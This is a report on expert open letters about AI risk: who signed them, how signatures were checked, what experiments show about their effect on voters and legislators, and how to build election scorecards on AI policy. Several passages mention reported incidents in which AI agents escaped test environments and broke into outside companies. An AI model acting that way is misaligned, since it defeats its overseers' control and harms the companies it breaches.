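Scientists' signatures matter most when a party doubts the technical claims. The signers of the extinction statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. The October 2026 letter was also a scientists' letter. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it, told BetaKit that the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and computer security. This was sensible because the letter was about containment, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts on keeping software off a network.

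FLI sought a much wider range of signers for the superintelligence statement. Hardin lists Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, along with evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry. Such a mixture makes it hard for a party to dismiss the concern as one only its opponents share. Famous signers also attract coverage, though some of it will be about them. Bloomberg's headline put Prince Harry before Hinton, although the prince's signature gives ministers no evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

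Humans First recruited signers from one political camp, presumably expecting a Republican president to listen to his own supporters more than to professors. More than 60 of Trump's allies signed. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names the group's chair, the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, as one of them. It also names Jason Van Beek of FLI and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another organisation critical of the industry.

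The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), published the day the letter came out, asked whether Kremer might be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a campaign started by effective altruists. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them work on AI risk.) The signers may still have been sincere. Bannon had been warning his audience about AI and jobs for more than a year. But organisers who publish their funders and partners on the first day leave less for a hostile journalist to uncover.

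Employees can claim inside knowledge of the companies and may be risking their careers by speaking. In an earlier employee letter, from June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, The Hill reported. Six of them withheld their names. "Pacing the Frontier" also allowed anonymous signatures, and on launch day it had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anonymity lets nervous employees take part, but it also meant that outsiders could not assess the expertise of almost a quarter of the signers.

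The signers also included senior executives, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would be better off if everyone held back but loses out by holding back alone. On this account, an executive can sincerely want help in slowing down and still keep training models until the others agree to stop. A sceptic could reply that an executive gives up very little by signing a letter about a future slowdown.

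### Why people signed the pause letter

People who sign the same text may not want the same thing. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signers of the pause letter, to ask for their reasons. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers. The paper was coursework at MIT and was not peer-reviewed, and its two student authors acknowledge that the sample is very small and biased. The paper is better evidence of the range of motives than of how common each one was.

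Almost no respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another early signer, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

Some signers hoped to influence the companies. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted regulators to act. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Many mainly wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making models behave as expected, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks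 even though the moratorium failed.

James Koppel worried most about human extinction, but many other respondents talked about misinformation, lost jobs, people's emotional attachment to chatbots or the power of a few large companies. The respondents agreed that AI should not be left entirely to the free market, but on little else about regulation. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing". Koppel thought it was unsafe to develop any system more powerful than GPT-4. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that would not restrict research.

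This limits what a campaigner can honestly claim. The number of signatures on the pause letter shows how many people were willing to sign it, but many of them may have opposed the pause itself. FLI said in its FAQs at the time that most signers had no part in drafting the letter and that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent".

If a party takes an interest, an adviser who rings three of the signers to ask about the details may hear three different policies. Organisers could reduce this risk by asking each signer, when they sign, which specific measures they support. The campaign could then tell a party how many signers back mandatory incident reporting, for example, and offer a few of them as spokespeople. "Pacing the Frontier" did a little of this by letting signers add public comments, which 70 of the first 1,134 did.

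### Hype, commercial interests and dissent

Critics of the pause letter said it exaggerated what AI could do. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They thought the hype drew attention to imaginary machine minds and away from the letter's own proposals on synthetic media. FLI answered that AI was already competitive with people at many kinds of tasks, and that FLI also took present harms such as discrimination seriously.

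The charge of hype was stronger in 2023 than it is now. When the scientists warned in October 2026 that AI systems could escape from test environments, they could point to cases in which this had happened, some disclosed by the developers themselves. The complaint about priorities is harder to answer, because ministers have limited time and a campaign for frontier AI safety competes with campaigns about AI and discrimination.

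Critics also questioned the signers' commercial motives. When AI executives signed the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. A company that says its product could threaten humanity is also saying that the product is powerful. Some critics suspected that Musk signed the pause letter to slow down OpenAI. Tegmark said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, though the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

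The best reply is that many signers had nothing to sell. Hinton, for instance, left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI. This reply defends the scientists but not the executives, so it makes sense to list the two groups separately and state each signer's employer. A campaign aimed mainly at persuading a party suspicious of big technology companies may do better without the executives.

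Experts disagree about AI risk, so a party that wants to do nothing can find a distinguished scientist who supports its position. Fortune (2023) reported in July 2023 on a rival letter by AI experts who played down the threat to humanity and argued that Britain could "lead the way" by setting professional and technical standards for AI jobs. LeCun's absence from the October 2026 letter is a more recent example of this disagreement.

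Organisers can reply that regulators often act before scientists are unanimous, but it is more useful to choose a demand that doesn't depend on who is right about extinction. The dissenters of July 2023 also wanted strong regulation and international collaboration, so they agreed with their opponents more than either side's headlines suggested. If LeCun is right that the recent incidents were engineering failures, that is also a reason to make engineers meet a standard.

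### Whom to address

None of the six main letters was addressed to a political party.

| Letter | Addressed to | What a party could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs, then governments | A moratorium, or measures such as liability for harm caused by AI |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Agreement that the risk is a priority |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | A prohibition with two conditions |
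| Humans First, May 2026 | President Trump | Testing and government approval before release |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government | Support for developing ways to slow AI down |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | AI developers and governments | Containment standards and incident reporting |

The same was true of the less prominent letters. The employees who signed the June 2024 letter addressed it to companies, and the "red lines" call appealed to governments.

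The Humans First letter came closest to addressing a party, since Trump dominates the Republican Party as well as the government. But The Decoder reported that the signers asked him for an executive order. He could have issued it without the party changing its platform, and a later president could revoke it.

It makes sense to write to governments because they can act immediately, whereas a party can only promise to act. But opposition parties can ignore a letter addressed to the government, even though research on party competition suggests that they are the most likely to respond. An organiser who wants a platform commitment should write to the leader and technology spokesperson of every party that might hold office, and offer them a sentence to adopt. One based on the October 2026 letter might read, "We will require AI developers to report containment failures to a public register." Campaigners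 in New Zealand wrote to party leaders, as a later section describes.

### When to publish

Letters get more attention after something has gone wrong. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, and 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reported the two stories together. Campaigners can prepare for such incidents by keeping a draft letter and a list of willing signers ready.

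The disadvantage is that others will be publishing too. A few days before "Pacing the Frontier", many AI companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later. Within days, policymakers heard that the industry wanted AI to be more open and that its staff wanted a way to slow it down. These positions can be reconciled, but a busy legislator may not try to do so.

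Other organisers time their letters to political events. On 30 October 2023, two days before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, Bengio and other experts published a letter asking for an international treaty. PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) describes their demands, which included global limits on the computation used to train a model. They also wanted a working group set up at the summit to draft a plan. The timing gave journalists covering the summit a reason to report the letter. But officials usually negotiate a summit's conclusions well in advance, so two days before was probably too late to get a working group onto the agenda.

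A letter published during an election campaign may also reach voters in time but come too late to influence a party's manifesto. None of the organisers of the six letters appears to have chosen a date to suit a party's drafting schedule. The October 2026 letter came at a convenient time in Australia, where the government was finalising national AI standards and planning legislation for 2027, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. But Labor had already held its platform conference in July.

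One solution is for the organisers to send the text privately to parties while they are drafting their platforms, then publish it once the platforms are out, with a note of which parties adopted the demand. The first step will get no coverage, and organisers may find it hard to persuade signers to wait for publication.

### Checking the names

False signatures were an avoidable embarrassment for the pause letter. FLI had shared the letter under embargo, but it spread early on social media, and pranksters added names to the list. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the names of Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top, which made it look as though Altman was calling on his own company to stop work. FLI removed both names and said it had tightened its checks, but Altman's name appeared again after the official launch, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's.

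FLI then stopped displaying new signatures until its staff could catch up, and said that it had directly verified the names near the top. But by then several people who worked in AI distrusted the whole list, which they told Gorrell was "basically impossible to vet". A false name can therefore make the real signatures less useful to an organiser.

The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature on the extinction statement by email or personal contact. This is slower than using an open web form and limits how many people can sign, but a list of a few hundred verified specialists is more useful to a party adviser than tens of thousands of unverified names. Organisers who also want mass support can collect it in a separate petition.

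A sensible procedure would be to collect signatures privately and reply to each person at a work address. The reply should contain the exact text of the letter, because people sometimes sign a draft that later changes. The organisers would publish a name only after the person confirmed the signature. For anonymous signers, they could ask a trusted outsider to check employment and say publicly how the check worked.

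A letter's signature total also needs a date and an explanation of who it includes, so that opponents can't make a discrepancy look like dishonesty. FLI's page for the pause letter shows 31,810 signatures, while Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 within two months of the launch. For the superintelligence statement, FLI's pages have shown both 71,390 and 134,015, and the lower total includes 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Such gaps may have innocent causes, such as vetting or pages that date from different times. "Pacing the Frontier", for example, grew from 1,134 signers on its first day to 1,324 in Willison's count.

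### After the launch

Campaigners often credit their letter with whatever happens next. In the week the pause letter came out, another group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to block new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. FLI described this as momentum that went "far beyond FLI's efforts", which was fair, but also said that UNESCO had used the letter to press its member states. Even if it did, UNESCO was asking them to adopt an existing framework rather than a moratorium.

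Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had floated an international "technology stability board" before the scientists published their October 2026 letter. The board would have a role in incident reporting, which is close to what the scientists wanted, but the letter can't have prompted the idea unless he had seen a draft. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The scientists now need to explain to her what the Act leaves out.

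A poll can help keep a letter in the news. FLI released one with its superintelligence statement, in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark used this to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", although the 64% figure was strong enough by itself. The poll doesn't support his claim, because people who reject the status quo or have no opinion don't necessarily oppose a race.

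FLI also followed up the Humans First letter with a poll. On 21 May, three days after the letter became public, Trump backed off an executive order on AI. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* called this a "last-minute turnabout", and the headline in Fortune (2026) credited technology billionaires with persuading him. The next day, FLI published its poll, in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing of AI models before release. The signers had lost on the order, but they could now show Republican candidates this figure.

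"Pacing the Frontier" got a response from at least one elected politician. On 4 August, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) issued a statement supporting it and calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" for AI. This is a stated position, the second rung of the ladder, and it goes further than the signers did, but it commits only Gottheimer. To learn whether his party agrees, someone would have to ask its leaders in writing whether they would put a specific rule in the next platform, and set a deadline for their reply.

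## What expert letters do to voters and legislators

A voter who reads an expert letter may learn that many specialists are worried. She may also become worried herself, come to support a policy or change her vote. Experiments on climate change suggest that people can learn what scientists think without changing their minds about policy, so evidence that a letter informs voters may not show that it has these other effects. There are fewer experiments on AI, and most tested headlines or campaign messages instead of letters.

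### Telling people that scientists agree

The main theory in this field is the gateway belief model. Suppose someone hears that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. According to the model, she raises her estimate of how many scientists agree, which strengthens her belief in climate change and her worry about it, and she then becomes more likely to support government action.

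Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people online. About a third read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and another third read a control message. The rest read the 97% message plus a statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. Participants had initially put the consensus at 84.9% on average, so most of them underestimated it.

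The 97% message had these effects, compared with the control message:

| Outcome | Effect (Cohen's d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

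Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.47 means that the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. On support for public action, the figure is about 51%, where 50% would mean the message had no effect.

Participants learned the fact but barely changed their views on policy. The effect might be larger in a more typical population, since 68% of participants had a university degree and many probably already believed in climate change. But the confidence interval makes a large average effect from a single message unlikely for people like these.

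The statement about a crisis had no additional effect on worry or support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that participants already knew roughly how many experts saw a crisis, or that 88% agreement was too low to persuade them. Earlier studies found that people discount such messages if they perceive even a little dissent among scientists. If 88% is too low, organisers of AI letters have a problem, because AI experts agree far less than that.

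In the 27-country study, participants on the right, and those with little trust in climate scientists, corrected their estimates of the scientific consensus more than others did, apparently because their estimates were lower to begin with. This is evidence against some critics' expectation that consensus messages will fail with people whose politics clash with the science, or even push them the other way.

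The lack of an effect on policy support is a more serious problem for the model. Its defenders can cite studies, mostly American, that found direct or indirect effects on support. Researchers infer an indirect effect when people who raise their estimate of the consensus also worry more, and people who worry more also support more action. These associations can appear even when people who read the message end up no more supportive, on average, than those who didn't. The comparison between readers and non-readers matters most to a campaigner who wants to change opinion on policy, and an earlier meta-analysis of climate messages also found no effect in that comparison.

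### What experts risk by taking sides

In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In the summer of 2021, Zhang showed half of a sample of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations and as an impartial one by 0.63. When Zhang offered articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, 37.1% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s, and the endorsement reduced that share by 14.2 percentage points. The endorsement also lowered their trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and Zhang found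 little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

Zhang measured these effects immediately after participants read the message, so the damage may fade. Even then, Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were about as likely as other Trump supporters to accept a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change.

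Most expert letters ask for a policy, which appears to be safer than endorsing a candidate. When experts endorse a candidate, the other candidate's supporters see that the experts are against their side, whereas any party can adopt a policy. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked over 1,200 American adults to read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as a co-author explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Wilson could discuss policy options, urge people to act or even make one specific recommendation without losing credibility, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. People trusted him less only when he supported building new nuclear power plants.

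So the risk to an expert's reputation depends on the policy they support. Supporting an AI safety institute is probably about as harmless as making Wilson's other recommendations. Supporting a prohibition on superintelligence may be closer to recommending nuclear power, although nobody seems to have tested either AI policy.

A letter that blames a particular government falls somewhere between what Kotcher and Zhang tested. Zhang asks whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust if it had criticised the Trump administration without endorsing Biden, and leaves the question to future research. Until then, the cautious approach is to send every party the same text on the same day and leave voting advice to other organisations.

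The public can also want politicians to follow the science without wanting scientists in politics. *An anchor in troubled times* describes German surveys in which 55.6% of respondents agreed in September 2019, in a question about climate protests, that political decisions should be based on science. In April 2020, when the question was about COVID, 81% agreed. Respondents were more divided on whether scientists should get involved in politics themselves.

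### Warnings about AI

Critics of the extinction statement feared that such warnings would distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

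People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. The main sign that the headlines distracted them from those harms came in the second experiment, where they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed statistical significance after adjusting for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants generally thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

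These experiments are good evidence that extinction headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. They don't show that busy ministers can attend to those problems and extinction risk at the same time. They also date from 2024, before the public had heard of AI agents breaking into real companies.

Attending an evening event on the subject may have a larger effect. Organisers surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Of those who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described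 experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend an evening event about extinction, so the result is weak evidence about the average voter. But people new to the subject changed their views most, as they did in the climate experiment. If the same is true of letters, the public will probably learn less from scientists' later warnings than from the first, unless those contain something new.

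Campaigners disagree about whether to lead with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a stake in the answer.

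The polling firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), all of them responded well to a story that began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to OpenAI's escaped agents, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are useful for finding a message but not for measuring its effect, because they are small and have no randomly assigned comparison group that hears something else.

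In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told 2,142 Americans about either the good or the bad effects of AI on the environment. Good news about AI made people less supportive of regulating it and more supportive of subsidies. Opinions on AI policy may therefore be fairly easy to move in either direction, perhaps because many people haven't had long to form them. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. If that is also true of safety warnings, a letter's content may matter more to voters than who signed it. The signatures may matter more to the journalists who decide whether to report the letter.

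### Messengers from one party

The organisers of the Humans First letter and the superintelligence statement recognised that politicians and clergy can also deliver a warning. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports a poll in which voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The three statements differed, so the poll can't separate the speaker's popularity from the statement's. An experiment could do so by attributing the same statement to different people.

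ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) has a similar limitation. In May, the group told 750 Republican voters that President Trump was considering a plan to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release, and asked what they thought of it. Support was 77%, with 47% strongly in favour. Some of these people may have been expressing support for Trump, and finding out how many would require asking another group the same question without his name.

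Party loyalty is likely to matter more as the parties' supporters move apart on AI. In the 2026 Axios Harris poll (The Washington Times, 2026), Democrats had almost no favourable view of AI companies, while Republicans' views had grown more positive. Two years earlier, the two groups had felt roughly the same. A letter that attacks the companies may now please Democrats and irritate Republicans, even when its demand would appeal to both.

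### Why 86% support may not win votes

Polls regularly find large majorities in favor of AI safety measures. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute campaigns on the issue, but other pollsters have also found majorities for regulation. In April, most respondents in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead in AI, although Republicans were less supportive.

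A party leader who sees these figures may still do nothing. Poll respondents consider one policy at a time and give up nothing by supporting it, whereas voters have to choose between parties that differ on taxes, housing, immigration and much else.

Suppose 860 of 1,000 voters want an off switch and 140 don't, but only ten people on each side care enough to change their vote over it. A party that promises the off switch gains ten votes and loses ten, and it may end up behind if technology companies then spend money against it. If 50 of the 860 cared that much, the promise would be worth making. A poll's headline figure measures support for a policy, but not its salience, which is how much it matters to people when they vote. Even a voter who cares intensely can't act on her view unless at least one party offers the policy and a rival doesn't.

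The AI Policy Institute also found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. This is closer to measuring salience, but people can expect an issue to matter to others without ranking it highly themselves. Pollsters could measure salience better by asking voters, before any mention of AI, which issues will decide their vote. Questions about hypothetical candidates provide some evidence, though it is weaker. The Institute for Family Studies used such questions and concluded that Trump voters in Republican states would turn against Republican candidates who pushed to accelerate AI, but respondents are probably more likely to say so after answering several questions about AI.

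The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interprets its own survey more hopefully, as an opportunity for either party, because concern is bipartisan and the public is waiting to see what politicians will do. A party that already has a policy would also be ready if an accident made voters care more.

### What legislators do with information

A letter could also influence politicians directly. The closest experiment on AI is *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* by Schiff and Schiff (2023), who worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails gave expert information about AI policy, and others told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The control emails gave only background on the think tank.

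Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories increased it by 34%. These are relative increases. If, for example, 5 in every 100 offices had engaged with the control emails, 6.4 would have engaged with expert information and 6.7 with stories. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. Engagement meant clicking on a fact sheet or story, or signing up for or attending a webinar, according to the researchers' account on The Living Library, a website about governance research. These actions show only attention, the weakest kind of effect, and an assistant may have done the clicking. Still, the results suggest that a letter's covering email should include a story about an actual incident as well as the list of professors.

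In Brazil, research findings changed what local governments did. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, and they changed their beliefs when they heard the findings, giving more weight to larger studies. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters encourage people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

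That is a large effect for a short briefing, but the conditions were ideal. Reminder letters are simple and raise revenue, and a mayor can introduce them without a legislature's approval. A frontier AI law is complicated, rich companies may oppose it, and no trial shows that it works. A summary of the research, *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), also warns that interest groups may overload local politicians with selective evidence, and AI companies can send letters and briefings too.

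Legislators also respond to information about their own voters. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely than their colleagues to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

This is one of the few experiments in which information changed recorded votes. The results were specific to each legislator's district, which most AI polls can't offer. The AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents, for instance, average about two for each of the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives. A campaign might do better to survey a few important districts thoroughly than to repeat a national poll.

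Politicians may pass information on to each other. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature in person on bills he had picked at random. Lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so a signatory may achieve more by thoroughly briefing one respected member than by writing to the whole chamber. Estimates of how far information spreads are less certain. A reanalysis of the New Mexico experiment put its total effect at nearly twice the original estimate after counting these spillovers, but Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, corrected his own results because of a coding error.

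Politicians' starting positions may also differ by party. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found Republican officials less supportive of AI regulation.

### From climate science to an AI letter

The climate experiments tested messages that give the percentage of experts who agree, which AI letters don't yet provide. A letter shows only how many people signed. If 400 scientists sign, readers don't know whether the others declined, agreed silently or never saw the text.

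Campaigners also could not show anything like 97% agreement among experts on the risk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as extinction from human-level AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asks AI experts how convincing they find different accounts of how a catastrophe might happen, to find out where they agree and disagree. Experts seem to agree more on policy. In earlier surveys cited in the study of local officials, they broadly supported regulation and safety measures. An organiser could ask everyone who published at a major AI conference whether they support one narrow demand, such as compulsory incident reporting, and publish the percentage in favour and the response rate. The climate results suggest that even this would do more to correct people's picture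 of expert opinion than to change their views on policy.

None of these experiments compared a real AI letter with the same text without its signatures, or showed readers a letter and told them that a prominent expert had refused to sign it. Two unfinished studies will add some evidence on AI opinion. Cornell researchers have registered a trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, and plan to include 1,500 people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, due to finish on 1 November 2026, participants reflect on different parts of their identity and then divide $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI.

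A campaign could also run its own experiment the next time it writes to candidates. It could send the letter to a randomly chosen half, wait two weeks, and ask all the candidates whether they support incident reporting before sending the letter to the rest. With 200 candidates in each half, a difference between 10% support without the letter and 20% with it would be about 2.8 standard errors, too large to blame on chance. A difference between 10% and 13% would be less than one standard error, so the campaign couldn't tell it from noise. Candidates might also forward the letter to those who hadn't received it, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. Campaigns can't run this experiment on party platforms, because most countries have only a handful of parties large enough to matter.

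## Building an election scorecard

Scorecard makers have to find out how politicians responded to expert letters calling for action, then turn questionnaires, manifestos, speeches and votes into marks. Small choices in this process can change which party comes first.

American groups developed the most familiar scorecard format, a single percentage, in the mid-twentieth century. According to Charnock's *More than a score*, the liberal Americans for Democratic Action and the conservative Americans for Constitutional Action reduced detailed tables of votes to one figure, which showed how often a legislator had voted the way the group wanted. A percentage fits on a leaflet, but it doesn't show which votes lowered the legislator's score.

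Organisers follow much the same steps whatever the format. They choose the policies, gather the parties' positions, code them, decide how to treat silence and set the grades. Then they let parties check their entries, publish the scorecard and correct mistakes. They should write down the marking rules before any answers arrive, because someone who already knows the answers will find it hard not to prefer the rule that produces the expected winner.

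### Choosing the policies

Campaigners in Australia asked about two policies in 2025, an AI safety institute and an AI law. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* explains that the organisers wanted narrow requests that were realistic in Australian politics. They sought answers from individual candidates as well as parties, because forecasts gave about a 40% chance of a parliament in which independents might hold the balance of power. A busy candidate can answer two questions in a minute, but if each question is worth one point, only three scores are possible and many candidates will tie.

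The Australian Conservation Foundation used a much longer scorecard in the same election, measuring the main parties and 18 independents against 16 outcomes divided into 54 tests. A party can't do well on that many tests with one well-chosen announcement, but researching every answer takes more work.

A new AI campaign could reasonably start with about five questions:

1. Will your party fund an AI safety institute?
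2. Will it require independent tests of frontier models before release?
3. Will it require developers to report serious incidents?
4. Will it make developers liable for harm that their systems cause?
5. Will it give a regulator the power to halt an unsafe deployment?

Three of these resemble demands in the *Founding Statement* of the AI Safety Voter Alliance (ASVA), a British group that plans to grade election candidates on AI safety. Its other demands, such as licences for frontier developers and limits on computing power, would make harder questions.

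Questions can also be too easy. Every party will say that it supports safe AI, so voters learn nothing from that answer about how the parties differ. Suppose six parties reply, which makes 15 pairs. If all six answer yes, the question separates none of those pairs. If one party says no, it separates five pairs, and if three do, it separates nine. A demand that every party rejects also separates none.

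A question that every party is likely to answer "yes" to may still be worth asking if the campaign mainly wants written promises it can follow up. The organiser can publish those replies without counting them towards the score.

### Gathering positions

The simplest method is to send every party the same questionnaire with the same deadline. The organiser then checks the replies against the party's publications, speeches and record in parliament. The Australian Conservation Foundation did this. When parties or candidates didn't reply, it assessed them on their public statements and policies alone, so a party couldn't hide an unpopular policy by ignoring the survey.

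Vinnies' *Report card*, from the Australian Catholic charity St Vincent de Paul Society, lists the parties and candidates who responded to its requests for feedback. The list includes Labor and the Greens but not the Liberal–National Coalition, which does have a column in the table. The list is useful because it shows readers which party passed up a chance to explain itself.

Coders need to read published text carefully. According to The Loop's guide to AI policies at Britain's 2024 election, the Conservatives wanted freer innovation and claimed that their party led the world on AI safety. A coder who searched the manifesto for "safety" might give the party a tick for praising its own record. Labour promised to regulate companies with the most powerful models. This is closer to a yes on the second question above, but regulation need not include independent tests, so partial credit would be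 fairer.

A party's votes are better evidence of what it is willing to do than its promises, but few parliaments have voted on frontier AI. ASVA plans to use one set of criteria until the British Parliament votes on AI safety laws, and to include those votes afterwards. Pane's scorecard of digital rights votes covered only the major parties, a limitation he acknowledged.

Parliaments also take decisions without a recorded vote. mySociety, a charity whose website TheyWorkForYou summarises MPs' voting records, discusses a British example in *Voting summaries update* (2025). Parliament passed new rules on a gambling levy by agreement, with no recorded opposition, although some members had objected in committee. One view is that the decision doesn't belong on any MP's record because nobody voted. The opposing view is that it belongs on every MP's record because it had an effect and they all let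 it through.

The same thing could easily happen with AI rules that ministers make under an existing law. One solution is to list such decisions without scoring them. mySociety already labels some votes "informative" and excludes them when it calculates whether an MP is for or against a policy.

The organiser also needs a rule for conflicting evidence. A reasonable one is to prefer the party's latest official statement and note any vote that contradicts it. A candidate's answer should count only for that candidate, since the party leadership may disagree.

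### Coding the answers

Coding means giving each piece of evidence a mark, such as yes, partial or no. Partial marks cause the most arguments, so the organiser should publish the rule for them in advance. Alliance for Animals' *Where do the parties stand on animal welfare this election* (2025) does so. The group wanted a national animal welfare commission, and it offered an amber tick to parties that would support a weaker measure, such as expanding the work of an existing inspector-general. An AI scorecard could likewise offer a partial mark to a party that would have an existing regulator test models.

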